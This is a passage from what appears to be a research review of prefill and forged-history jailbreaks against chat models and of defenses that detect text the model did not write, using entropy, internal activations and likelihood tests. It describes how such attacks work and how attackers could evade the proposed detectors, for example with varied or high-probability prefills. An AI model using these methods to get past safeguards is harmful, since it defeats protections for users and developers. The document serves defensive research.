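Do (2026) found a much lower range of success rates in *Sockpuppeting*, a post for the security vendor Trend Micro. Do tried 14 kinds of attack on 11 models, with 420 attempts per model. The success rate was highest on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 15.7%, compared with 8% on Claude Sonnet 4, 1.4% on GPT-4o and 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini. Three further models scored zero because the services hosting them rejected the prefills.

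These figures do not show that hosted models are safer. Do also ran Qwen3-32B on the company's own machines and got a rate of only 3.3%. Struppek and colleagues reached 98% on Qwen3 32B with much more dangerous requests. One reason is that Do counted individual attempts, while their figure counts requests for which any of 115 attempts worked. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

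$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.033$ and $n = 115$, this is 98%. The close match is partly luck, because some requests are harder than others and so real attempts at the same request are not independent. But the calculation shows how much the counting method can matter.

The goals also differed. Do tried to obtain malicious code and the developer's hidden instructions, and one successful example was a single line of code that makes a browser show a message. The post gives no success rates without prefills, so we can't tell how much the prefills added. Trend Micro also sells the scanner that Do used. The 99% success rate that Brůna and colleagues obtained on Gemini 3 Flash Preview through Google's own service is better evidence of how vulnerable a hosted model can be.

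The Gemini result also shows that prefills can be hard to block. Google's main interface for the model rejects them, but a second interface, which Google provides for compatibility with software written for OpenAI's models, accepted them.

### Forged earlier turns

Attackers who cannot prefill the current answer can try forging earlier turns instead. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores how a forged history, which can include an agreement the model never gave, can make a model more likely to answer a harmful request. In Do's test, the most effective attacks told the model that it had no restrictions, inserted a reply in which it accepted this, and then added a prefill. These attacks accounted for most of the successes, but Do's results do not show how much the forged turn contributed, because the attacks also used a false role and a prefill.

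Other attackers remove text that would encourage a refusal. *GRAF* (2025) reports that models are more likely to refuse a request if their earlier answers contain refusals or safety warnings. Its attack therefore drops refused questions from the conversation and has another model strip the warnings from the remaining answers. This is difficult for a detector of foreign text to catch, because the remaining text is partly the target's own content in another model's wording, and some of the tampering is only deletion.

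The gain from forging a model's turn can be small. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) splits a harmful question into pieces and asks the model to put them together. Some models refused before the last step, so the researchers replaced the refusal with a forged reply inviting the user to continue. This raised the success rate only slightly on every model they tested.

Some attacks put the foreign text in a user message instead of the assistant turn. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) describes fake conversations placed inside a user's message, which the model may treat as real history. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes a similar attack using forged reasoning, written by another model in the target's style. The company's software can identify this text as the user's because it arrived in a user message, but a detector that examines only the assistant turn would miss it. The proposed defense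 would need to cover any text that the model might take for its own, wherever it appears.

### Following text without being fooled by it

These attacks show that any signal of foreign text that models carry does not reliably protect them by default, but they do not show that the signal is missing. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a Llama 3 model could often detect when someone had prefilled its answer. Struppek and colleagues found that models from the same family readily followed harmful prefills. The first study used harmless prefills, so the comparison is not exact, but Kwon's account of ordinary text continuation explains how a model could detect a prefill and still follow it.

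The attacks also don't show that a defense built on the signal would fail. In nearly all of these experiments, the model had to notice the foreign text and refuse on its own, without a separate detector or training to act on the signal. Whether either would help depends on how clear the signal is, and neither Struppek and colleagues nor Brůna and colleagues measured how surprising the inserted text was to their target models.

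## Signals inside the model that mark text as its own

A transcript cannot prove who wrote a passage, but a model's internal processing might still differ between text it would have written and other text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's certainty about the next token differs in this way. They also found that a model relies on a different mechanism when it reports a prefill in words.

### More certainty on its own text

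Their main measure is entropy, the expected surprise at the next token. Unlike the excess surprise $E$, it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median next-token entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. At 0.02 nats, the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, while 1.74 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about six. But web pages also differ from chat answers in subject, style and format, so this comparison is weak evidence that authorship causes the difference.

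A better experiment gave the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", to Llama and four chat models from other developers. Llama then read each answer in the assistant turn, in a user message and without chat formatting. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant turn. When Llama's base model read the same texts, its entropy did not distinguish the chat model's answers from the others.

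The researchers had each of the five models read the answers of all five, to check whether Llama's answers were simply easier for any model to predict. Each model was most certain on its own answers. If Llama's were just easier, every model would have been most certain on those.

Overall, entropy is 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own text than on other text, according to the paper. When all five models played a pirate, each was still most certain on its own pirate answers. Within Llama, entropy was lowest when the default Assistant read its own text, and somewhat higher when another role read its own. A company that gives its chatbot a distinctive role would therefore need to measure the normal entropy for that role.

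### Differences with size and training

In the paper's comparison of model sizes, models with about 2 billion parameters were roughly as certain on other models' answers as on their own, although the abstract says the gap holds across size classes. The gap grew with each step in size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion parameters. Each size includes only two or three models, from different developers, so size may not be the only cause.

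To see when the gap appears in training, Asvin G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages. The base model had essentially no gap. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, produced a gap only in the assistant turn. In the other two formats, the model was less certain on its own text than on other models' text. After the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the gap was present in all three formats. A final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, widened it.

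This order is surprising because the first two stages train on stored text, so the gap can develop without training on the model's own fresh output. The researchers suggest that training only on the assistant's words may be enough to start it. The spread to other formats matters because some attacks place a fake conversation inside a user message. A signal confined to the assistant turn would not detect these attacks, but the signal in later versions of OLMo-3 might.

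### How surprise changes certainty

One possible explanation is that a model tracks how surprising recent tokens were and becomes more certain when they were unsurprising. Even Llama's base model behaves this way to some extent. When the researchers had it generate text at a low temperature, which favors likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, entropy stayed roughly flat.

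For a more controlled test, they took a fixed context in which the model had entropy $H$, added a single token with surprise $S$, and measured the new entropy $H'$. They repeated this with 20 tokens per context, from the most likely to much less likely ones. With $\Delta H = H' - H$, a straight line described the results fairly well:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

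The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which is how far the token's surprise exceeded its expected value, as a share of that value. The slope $a$ measures how strongly the model's uncertainty responds to this excess. The intercept $\beta$ is the relative change in uncertainty after a token exactly as surprising as expected. For the model's own tokens, $S$ equals $H$ on average, so $\beta$ is also the average relative change after them.

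The slope was similar for the base model reading web pages, the chat model reading web pages, and the chat model starting an answer in a chat. The intercept was near zero for both models on web pages but strongly negative in chats. So at the start of an answer, the chat model becomes more certain even after an ordinary token, and a surprising token counteracts this.

As a made-up example, let $a = 0.3$ and $H = 2$ nats, with $\beta = -0.2$ in a chat and $0$ on a web page. A token with the expected surprise of 2 nats lowers the entropy to 1.6 nats in the chat and leaves it at 2 on the web page. A token with a surprise of 6 nats has a relative excess of $(6-2)/2 = 2$, so in the chat the relative change in entropy is $0.3 \times 2 - 0.2 = 0.4$ and the entropy rises to 2.8 nats.

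Because the formula divides by $H$, the same token has a larger relative effect where the model was more certain. If $H$ had been 0.5 in the chat, the token with a surprise of 6 would have raised it about fourfold, to 2.05. This could help a defense, because a model about to refuse often assigns high probability to its first words, and "Sure" would then be a large surprise. The researchers took their chat measurements at the first token of the answer, where a prefill begins, but their questions were harmless, and the line may not hold for tokens as unlikely as an attacker's.

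The line alone does not show that the model uses a record of surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether it does by changing the activity in Llama's layers, the 80 successive steps in which it processes each token. They first grouped this activity by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. Then they steered the model by shifting its activity toward one of these averages, leaving the text unchanged. Steering toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering toward low surprise lowered it.

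Llama also has patterns that track its own entropy, but steering along them hardly changed the output. Across targets spanning 0.93 nats, entropy in chats moved by only 0.04 nats. Because steering along a pattern that tracks a quantity does not always change the output, the surprise result is more convincing evidence of a cause. The researchers still do not know how the surprise patterns alter the model's certainty, and they think surprise accounts for only part of the gap.

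The patterns also depend on whose text the model is reading. When the researchers replaced Llama's answers with those of a small Qwen model and kept the conversation format the same, the patterns tracking surprise and entropy pointed in directions almost unrelated to those for Llama's own text. Internal activity might therefore give a detector more information than the output probabilities do. However, these patterns are averages over many tokens, and the researchers did not try to classify individual passages with them.

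On web pages, most of the chat model's patterns stayed close to the base model's, and they diverged only on the chat model's own answers. This suggests another explanation for why Qi and colleagues found that chat models predict the later words of harmful answers much as base models do. The similarity could partly arise because those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and were therefore foreign to the chat models, and not only because safety training affects just the first few words.

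### A stored topic

Chat models often settle on a topic before they write anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food", and the chat model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's on every request. A prefill such as "Haggis is" made the chat model less certain of what follows, perhaps because it conflicted with the topic the model had settled on. (The paper's figure and caption both show this, although one sentence in the text states the opposite.) The same prefill made the base model more certain, presumably because it narrowed down a topic that was still open.

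The researchers then tested whether Llama could report a prefill in words. They told it in a system prompt there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its response. Llama had to answer the question, examine its answer for signs of a prefill, and end with a verdict.

The researchers suspected that the model's activations at the user's message stored its intended topic, and that the model compared the answer with that topic. To test this, they edited the key-value cache, where every layer stores numbers called keys and values for each token. Later tokens use these through attention to find and retrieve information about that token. By overwriting the entries for the user's message, the researchers could change what the model retrieved from it without changing the visible text.

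One version of the experiment tried to create a false alarm. Llama answered "Think of a food" freely and, without interference, correctly said there had been no prefill. The researchers then replaced the entries for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. The answer no longer matched the topic Llama seemed to have been given, and Llama reported a prefill. The swap worked on all eight topics for at least one choice of timing, and on five when made at the first token of the answer.

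In the other version, the researchers tried to hide a real prefill. They inserted "Haggis is" after "Think of a food", then swapped in the entries from the request to describe haggis, so that haggis appeared to be the plan. They used the five topics on which prefills of 4 to 15 tokens had reliably triggered a report. Before the swap, the model's probability of answering "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 on four topics and 0.16 on the fifth, chemical elements.

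The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. The model must therefore make the comparison when asked, rather than retrieve a result it computed while writing.

These results are good evidence of a mechanism but not of a reliable detector. On three of the eight topics, short prefills did not reliably trigger a report, even though the system prompt had warned the model about prefills. The researchers also counted a false alarm as successful if it worked at any of several moments.

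To test whether the comparison used surprise, they split the effect of the swap into the part that lay along the patterns tracking surprise and entropy, and everything else. Applying only the surprise and entropy part did not change the verdict, while applying only the rest reproduced the full effect. The explicit report thus seems not to use the surprise patterns that influence the model's certainty.

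The separation may be less clean for other kinds of self-recognition. G. steered the same Llama model along a direction that tracks entropy while asking whether it had written a summary. Depending on the steering direction, the model claimed nearly every summary or almost none, regardless of whether it or a human had written them. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because the text was in a user message and the question was about authorship, but it suggests that entropy plays a part in some explicit claims.

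The model computes the stored topic from the user's message, so the topic is the same whoever wrote the answer and is not a memory of having written something. This helps a defense because a prefill cannot alter the activity at the user's message, including the harm information Kwon found there. If a model stores an intention to refuse the same way it stores a topic, that intention would still be available for comparison with "Sure, here is". However, a genuine answer on an unusual topic might also look like a prefill. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested neither possibility.

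### Planting an intention

In Lindsey's experiment with forced words, Claude models were less likely to disown the word "bread" when he planted a pattern for it, which suggests that the models make a similar comparison. He obtained each pattern by recording the model's activity when it was about to answer a request to talk about the word, so the pattern plausibly resembles an intention to say the word.

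Lindsey used 50 pairs, each with a sentence and a forced word, and had another model judge whether each reply called the word an accident. In some trials he added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The matching pattern had a larger effect. This effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in many of the others.

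Adding the pattern to Opus 4.1 worked best slightly past the middle of its layers. In Lindsey's other tests of whether the model could report its internal states, it worked best about two-thirds of the way through. He takes this difference as a sign that models use several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability. To explain how the model detects forced words, he suggests that some attention components compare the output with the model's earlier prediction, but he did not trace them. He stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable.

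*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives further evidence that models can draw on cached activity. Researchers planted a concept in an open-weight model's cache and stopped interfering before asking the model about it. After reading an explanation of how this might work, the model detected the concept in 39.9% of cases, with false alarms in 0.8%.

It is less clear that models can tell such interference from other anomalies. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated another of Lindsey's tests, in which a model has to say whether someone has injected a thought, and added trials in which only the text of the prompt was odd. Three open-weight models could not reliably tell these trials from ones that changed their internal activity, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. An anomaly detector might be enough for a defense, which does not need true introspection,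 but it could also react to a strange request from an ordinary user.

### A direction for "self"

Ackerman and Panickssery found a further signal in Llama3-8b-Instruct, which they had tested on recognizing its own writing. They took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that the model had attributed correctly. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of text to get a vector associated with "self".

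Pushing the model's activity along this direction in layers 14 to 16 could make it claim to have written every text, and pushing the other way could make it deny writing any, whoever the author was. Removing the direction reduced its claims of authorship by 50% to 60% but had no effect on unrelated multiple-choice tasks, so the direction was not just a general tendency to agree. Applying the push only to the text being judged, and not to the model's reply, also changed which texts the model claimed.

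The direction does not appear to measure probability, since the correlations between probability and the model's choices were inconsistent and never exceeded 0.16. Asvin G. and Lindsey think their own results may explain why. If explicit claims about authorship and changes in entropy depend on different mechanisms, a model can be more certain on its own text without using that certainty to judge who wrote it.

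Researchers can use this direction to control the model's claims about authorship, but measuring activity along it may not accurately detect the model's own writing. When the model saw one text at a time and researchers did not alter its activity, it was only slightly better than chance at telling its own writing from a human's, with accuracy between 52% and 66% on four sets of texts. Activity along the direction differed only slightly between the model's texts and the human texts, and it correlated only weakly with the model's claims.

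The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or highly technical. Post-training encourages the cheerful, conversational style, so it is a reasonable cue that a chat model wrote the text. But a detector built on this direction could miss a simple attack like "Sure, here is", which is also cheerful, and flag an ordinary answer about organic chemistry because it is technical.

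Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the direction could protect against forged earlier answers. A developer would add it to the model's real output and subtract it from all outside text. They also propose monitoring it as a warning system, but they tested neither idea.

### What a defense could use

Large chat models carry two or more signals that distinguish text they would have written from other text, at least when the text is harmless. These signals call for different defenses. One is surprise or entropy, which a company could compute from the model's probabilities without asking it anything. Another is the model's comparison of the text with a stored topic. To use that, the company would have to question the model or find the comparison in its internal activity. The signals can also conflict, since a prefill in likely words might cause little surprise and still be on the wrong topic.

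None of the papers that found these signals tried them as a defense against a jailbreak. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, later asked open-weight models Lindsey's question after harmful prefills. They found that recognition appeared only in models with at least 8 billion parameters and depended heavily on the models' refusal mechanisms. Newer models may have clearer signals than the models Asvin G. and Lindsey studied. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that several could tell genuine earlier answers from replaced ones well above chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models tested.

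Typical prefills are short, which is a more basic problem for the entropy signal. The gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats is an average over whole answers, and entropy varies a great deal from token to token. Suppose the gap is 0.3 nats and the standard deviation across tokens is 0.7. If the tokens were independent, an average over 300 of them would have a standard error of 0.04 nats, and the gap would be easy to see. Over 12 tokens, the length of a short attack prefill, the standard error would be 0.2 nats, and many genuine openings would look foreign.

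The opening words of an answer may be especially hard to judge. G. measured the surprise of in-character answers under the same role prompt that had produced them, and reports 15 to 22 nats for the first token. A surprise of 15 nats corresponds to a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so these figures are very unlikely to come from ordinary sampling and may come from how he presented the answers for rereading. A detector that compares a stored answer with newly computed probabilities could have the same problem, and would have to avoid treating every first token as foreign.

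A company could also measure entropy over the model's continuation. Asvin G. and Lindsey found the effect of a short prefill by averaging over tokens 6 to 300 of the response, with ten responses per condition. But by token 300, a model that followed a harmful prefill has already written much of the harmful answer, so the company would have to hold back the text until the check was complete.

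## Detecting foreign text by its likelihood

A company that hosts a model can compute the probability the model assigns to each token in the assistant turn and flag text that the model was unlikely to write. A separate program does the checking, so the defense doesn't depend on the model noticing the text or refusing to continue it. Short attack prefills are hard to catch without also flagging much of the model's own text.

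The calculation takes little extra compute, because a model has to process the earlier text anyway before it can continue a conversation, and this produces a probability for nearly every token. *The Model's Tell* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models, already report these values. Karvonen and colleagues write that models often process existing text 3 to 5 times faster than they generate new text, because they can process many existing tokens in parallel.

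With a prefill, the company usually knows that the customer supplied the text, since it arrives as an unfinished assistant message, so the test can only show how far the text departs from what the model would have written. The test is more useful when a developer or website visitor stores the conversation history, because forged answers may be mixed with genuine ones.

### What to measure

Write $s_t = -\ln P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the surprise of token $t$, and $H_t$ for the model's entropy just before it. A company could compute any of these from a text of $n$ tokens:

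| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean surprise | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Highest mean in any window of $w$ tokens | $\max_i \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=i}^{i+w-1} s_t$ |
| Largest single-token surprise | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Excess surprise | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (s_t - H_t)$ |
| Impossible token | whether any $y_t$ lies outside $A_t$, the set the program could have picked from |
| Log likelihood ratio | $\Lambda = \ln Q(y \mid x) - \ln P_M(y \mid x)$ |

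Most papers report mean surprise as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to that mean. The largest single-token surprise can reveal an odd token that an average would hide, but it leaves out all the other tokens. The window is a compromise between the mean and the maximum.

Excess surprise accounts for open requests such as "Think of a food", to which even genuine answers are fairly surprising. But Asvin G. and Lindsey found that surprising tokens make the model less certain of what follows, so foreign text can raise the entropy that the formula subtracts, which cancels some of the signal.

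The impossible-token test works because many services do not sample from the whole vocabulary. With a top-k setting, the sampler picks only from the $k$ most likely tokens. With a top-p setting, it picks from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. A token outside the allowed group cannot have come from the sampler, so in theory this test never flags genuine text. But it detects nothing if the service samples from the full vocabulary, which a developer can often choose to do.

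The likelihood ratio requires a second distribution, $Q$, that describes what attackers write. $Q$ could be another language model, such as an uncensored one that a company uses to generate attack prefills. The ratio is high when the text is much more probable under $Q$ than under the defended model.

### A 20-token prefill

As an illustration, take an attack prefill of 20 tokens. The model was about to refuse, so the first token has a surprise of 9.2 nats, a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The other 19 tokens follow naturally from it and have 0.3 nats each. The total is

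$$9.2 + 19 \times 0.3 = 14.9 \text{ nats}$$

and the mean is 0.745. Suppose genuine 20-token openings have an average mean surprise of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If these means follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of genuine openings lies at

$$0.4 + 2.33 \times 0.2 \approx 0.87$$

and the prefill passes. The 19 ordinary tokens have diluted the one that gave it away. A five-token window starting at the first token has a mean of 2.08 nats, and the largest single surprise is 9.2, so either of those tests might catch it.

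Whether they do depends on how often genuine text contains such a token. A surprise of 9.2 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for that particular token, but the false positive rate can be higher because a vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens and the probabilities of the unlikely ones add up. If tokens at or below this probability had a combined probability of 1% at each position, about 18% of genuine 20-token openings would contain at least one.

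The company can account for this by measuring the combined probability directly:

$$r_t = \sum_{v:\, P_M(v) \le P_M(y_t)} P_M(v)$$

Here $P_M(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and $r_t$ is the chance of drawing a token at least as unlikely as the one in the text. On genuine text, $r_t$ is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. A company that flags an opening when any of its 20 tokens has $r_t$ below 0.05% will therefore flag at most 1% of genuine openings. A model that is nearly certain to refuse gives little probability to anything else, so $r_t$ for "Sure" could well be below 0.05%.

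This makes the first token very important, and G. also measured surprises of 15 to 22 nats there in text the model itself had written. A company would first have to make sure its test reproduces the exact sequence of tokens the model was given, including the markers that open the turn.

Setting the threshold separately for each request could also make the mean useful. The average of 0.4 covers openings to all sorts of requests. If the model reliably refuses a particular request, its own openings will nearly all be stock refusals with very low surprise, and 0.745 may stand out. To check, the company could have the model write 99 fresh openings to the same request. If the text being checked is also genuine, the chance that it is the most surprising of the 100 is at most 1%, as long as ties don't count. This test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but each check requires generating about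 2,000 extra tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe an audit of hosted models that takes a similar amount of computation. It compares one answer from the service with typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model.

### Comparing the model with an attacker

The likelihood ratio has a useful mathematical property: it comes with a limit on false alarms, whatever the length of the text. Suppose the company flags a text when $Q(y \mid x)/P_M(y \mid x)$ exceeds $e^t$, and let $F$ be the set of texts it would flag. Every text in $F$ satisfies

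$$P_M(y \mid x) < e^{-t}\, Q(y \mid x)$$

Adding this up over all the texts in $F$ gives the probability that the model writes one of them:

$$P_M(F) = \sum_{y \in F} P_M(y \mid x) \;\le\; e^{-t} \sum_{y \in F} Q(y \mid x) \;\le\; e^{-t}$$

The last step holds because the probabilities in $Q$ add up to at most 1. So on genuine text the ratio exceeds $e^t$ with probability at most $e^{-t}$. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1%, the company needs $t = \ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

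The proof holds even if $Q$ describes attackers incorrectly, as long as the company fixed $Q$ before it saw the text. A bad guess makes the test miss attacks, but does not produce more false positives than the limit allows. If $Q$ is right, no other test with the same false positive rate catches more attacks, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

How much this helps depends on how predictable the attacker is. If the attacker always uses the same 20-token prefill, $Q$ gives that text a probability of 1, $\Lambda$ is 14.9, and the limit is $e^{-14.9}$, or about 3 in 10 million. This is the probability that the model would write that exact opening itself. The test therefore has almost no false alarms, but an attacker can defeat it by changing one word.

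An attacker who chooses at random from 115 fixed openings costs the test $\ln 115 \approx 4.7$ nats, and the limit rises to about 4 in 100,000, which is still very good. Now suppose the attacker writes a new opening each time, and $Q$ gives this one a surprise of 12 nats, as if it were one of about 163,000 equally likely openings. Then

$$\Lambda = 14.9 - 12 = 2.9, \qquad e^{-2.9} \approx 5.5\%$$

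The proof guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 5.5%, though the actual rate could be lower. A threshold of 4.6 guarantees a rate of at most 1%, but the test then misses this prefill.

So 14.9 nats of surprise can be overwhelming or weak evidence, depending on how many other things an attacker might have written. The company can hedge by averaging several distributions, one for each style of attack. With four equally weighted distributions, the log-likelihood ratio is at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ nats lower than if the company had known which style to expect. An attacker can also reduce the evidence by choosing words to which the model assigns high probability.

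### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most conversations are not attacks, so even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Take a million checks of assistant turns, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a test that catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags

$$0.90 \times 1{,}000 = 900 \quad \text{attacks}$$

$$0.01 \times 999{,}000 = 9{,}990 \quad \text{genuine turns}$$

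Only about one alarm in 12 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.09% without catching fewer attacks. A likelihood ratio threshold of about 7 nats guarantees that rate.

The varied attacker's prefill is $e^{2.9} \approx 18$ times as likely under $Q$ as under the model. If $Q$ is accurate, this raises the probability of an attack from the base rate of 0.1% to only 1.8%. The fixed prefill is about 3 million times as likely under $Q$ as under the model, which makes an attack almost certain.

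Blocking every flagged turn would be a poor policy with these numbers, but only about 1% of turns are flagged, so a company could send them to a slower check for harmful content. That check would still miss the 100 attacks that were never flagged. It would also have to handle legitimate prefills, such as the developer's `{`, which the 9,990 false alarms don't include.

### When genuine text looks unlikely

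These calculations assume that the company knows the distribution from which the model's own text came. Several ordinary features of a hosted service can make this assumption false.

The developer can usually set the sampling temperature. At temperature $T$, the program does not sample from the model's original probabilities but from

$$P_T(v) = \frac{P_M(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P_M(u)^{1/T}}$$

where $u$ runs over the vocabulary. Take a position with two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 2, the program draws them with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Someone who scores the result with the original probabilities will measure an average surprise of 0.65 nats, against an entropy of 0.33. The text is genuine and still has an excess surprise of 0.33 nats per token. At a temperature of 0.5, the excess is about −0.19, which leaves room for foreign text to pass unnoticed.

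A company can correct for the temperature if it knows which one was used. When the developer keeps the conversation history, the model may have generated earlier answers at different temperatures, and an attacker can claim whichever one makes the forged text look most normal. A company without its own record would have to allow for the highest temperature it offers.

Computers also don't reproduce a model's probabilities exactly. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same input through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always picking the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. The order in which a chip adds numbers changes the rounding, and this order can depend on how busy the server is. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, other customers' requests can affect which part the model uses.

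Such differences should barely change the mean surprise of a long answer. They matter more for the impossible-token test, because a token near the edge of the permitted set can be inside it on one machine and outside it on another. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap the penalty for a token outside the set, so that one borderline token can't decide the result. They also recommend collecting genuine text from every acceptable combination of hardware and software before setting a threshold. Pooling this text reduces false alarms but makes small deviations harder to detect. When they pooled text from two types of chip for Qwen3-30B-A3B, they had trouble distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from one of 1.0.

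If a company updates a model during a conversation, the earlier answers come from a different model. Even a change in numerical precision might be enough to make them look foreign. Karvonen and colleagues want to catch such substitutions, and their method can almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits, using 300 tokens and a shared random seed. For a company looking for forged answers, that detection would be a false alarm if the company itself had compressed the model.

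Software faults have a similar effect. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and systematically prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled. Among other things, Claude produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. Claude did write this text, but a likelihood test could reasonably have flagged it as foreign.

Long histories also produce more false positives. If the test has a false positive rate of 1% per answer and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one answer in 39% of genuine conversations with 50 answers. To bring that rate down to 1% per conversation, the company needs about $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ more nats of evidence for each answer.

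The likelihood ratio handles length fairly well within a single answer. On genuine text, its expected value after the next token is never more than its current value. The limit of $e^{-t}$ therefore still holds, by Ville's inequality, when a company recomputes the ratio after every token and stops as soon as it crosses the threshold. A long forged answer also provides more evidence than a short prefill. If each token adds an average of 0.1 nats to $\Lambda$, 300 tokens add 30 nats.

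The context of an old answer may no longer be complete when the test scores it. Developers shorten long conversations to save money, and an answer can look unlikely once the message it refers to is gone. If the service leaves a reasoning model's chain of thought out of the history, the test has to score the answer without it. The history also normally comes back as text, which the software may split into different tokens from those the model generated. A company could avoid most of these problems by saving each answer's tokens and settings when the model writes it, but it could then check the text against that record instead of using the test.

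### Perplexity filters for user messages

In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas, and separately Jain and colleagues, proposed a similar defense that blocks user prompts with high perplexity. Their main target was GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. The string is often gibberish, so a language model assigns it very low probability.

*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) describes how to run the filter of Jain and colleagues on a hosted model whose probabilities are unavailable. A small older model, GPT-2, scores the prompt instead. The threshold is the highest perplexity that GPT-2 gives to any of the harmful requests in their original, natural wording, so that the filter blocks none of them. The filter therefore does not measure whether a request is harmful.

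Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, included a perplexity filter among the defenses they tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set its threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection that includes many safe requests that sound dangerous. The filter caught these shares of four kinds of input:

| Input | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
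|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GCG | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 32.8% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Prefill attack | 39.2% | 0% | 43.7% |

AutoDAN produces jailbreak prompts in readable language. Hu and colleagues say such methods were developed because GCG requires a lot of computation and perplexity filters can catch its prompts. The filter that caught every GCG attack caught at most about two-thirds of the AutoDAN prompts, and none on Mistral.

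Later attacks are even harder to distinguish from normal use. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) used each target model to measure the perplexity of 5,000 harmless opening messages from real users, and set the filter's threshold at the 90th percentile. The threshold was 378 for Llama-3-8B, where the paper's attack prompts averaged 78, and 304 for Llama-3-70B, where they averaged 66. A filter could therefore reject one in ten harmless messages and still let through an attack of average perplexity, though these averages don't show that every attack would pass.

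The thresholds in that study ranged from 245 on Mistral-7B to 536 on Qwen2.5-7B for the same kind of messages. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects to perplexity filters based on language models partly because their values are not comparable across models. It instead scores text by the frequency of short word sequences and sets the limit so that 99.9% of real text passes. For detecting a model's own text, however, perplexity's dependence on the model is an advantage, because the detector must judge whether that particular model would have written the text.

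The failure of prompt filters only partly predicts failure in the assistant turn. People write all kinds of messages, so an attacker only has to produce something a person might plausibly type. A perplexity of 378 corresponds to 5.9 nats per token, far more than the roughly 0.4 nats in the 20-token example. A model's own answers vary much less, which allows a far stricter threshold. In the assistant turn, the attacker also has to write something likely at that exact point in the conversation. "Sure, here is" would pass any fluency filter, but it is very unlikely right after a request that the model always refuses.

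### Tests on the assistant's text

The prefill results of Hu and colleagues are the closest published evidence, but they are a poor test of the proposal. The paper does not specify whether the filter scored the request, the prefill or both. The filter caught almost none of the harmful requests without prefills, so its detections on Qwen and Llama probably came from the prefills. But Hu and colleagues set its threshold on user prompts, where high surprise is normal, rather than on the models' own answers. The detection rates of 39%, 0% and 44% therefore show that an ordinary prompt filter is inadequate, but not whether a threshold suited to the assistant turn would do much better. On the same attacks, their own detector, which reads internal activity related to refusal, caught about 99% on all three models.

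Other researchers have applied likelihood tests to model output for different purposes. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for tampered responses by computing perplexity in a sliding window, and flags a response if any window exceeds the threshold. Human judges in the study marked 95% to 100% of responses with inserted stock phrases as tampered with, compared with 14% for the paper's own attack, which works through a preamble, and 12% for untouched responses. These judgments suggest that tampering is much easier to spot when it adds formulaic text, though they don't measure how well the perplexity test works.

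Research on verifying hosted models is closer to the question of who wrote a text. Karvonen and colleagues use mean surprise, computed with a trusted copy of the model, as a baseline for their own method. A test for foreign text would use the same calculation. But they are looking for a substituted model or a wrong setting, which affects all of the output, so they can combine evidence from thousands of tokens. A prefill may have only 20 tokens, and its author may have chosen them to avoid detection.

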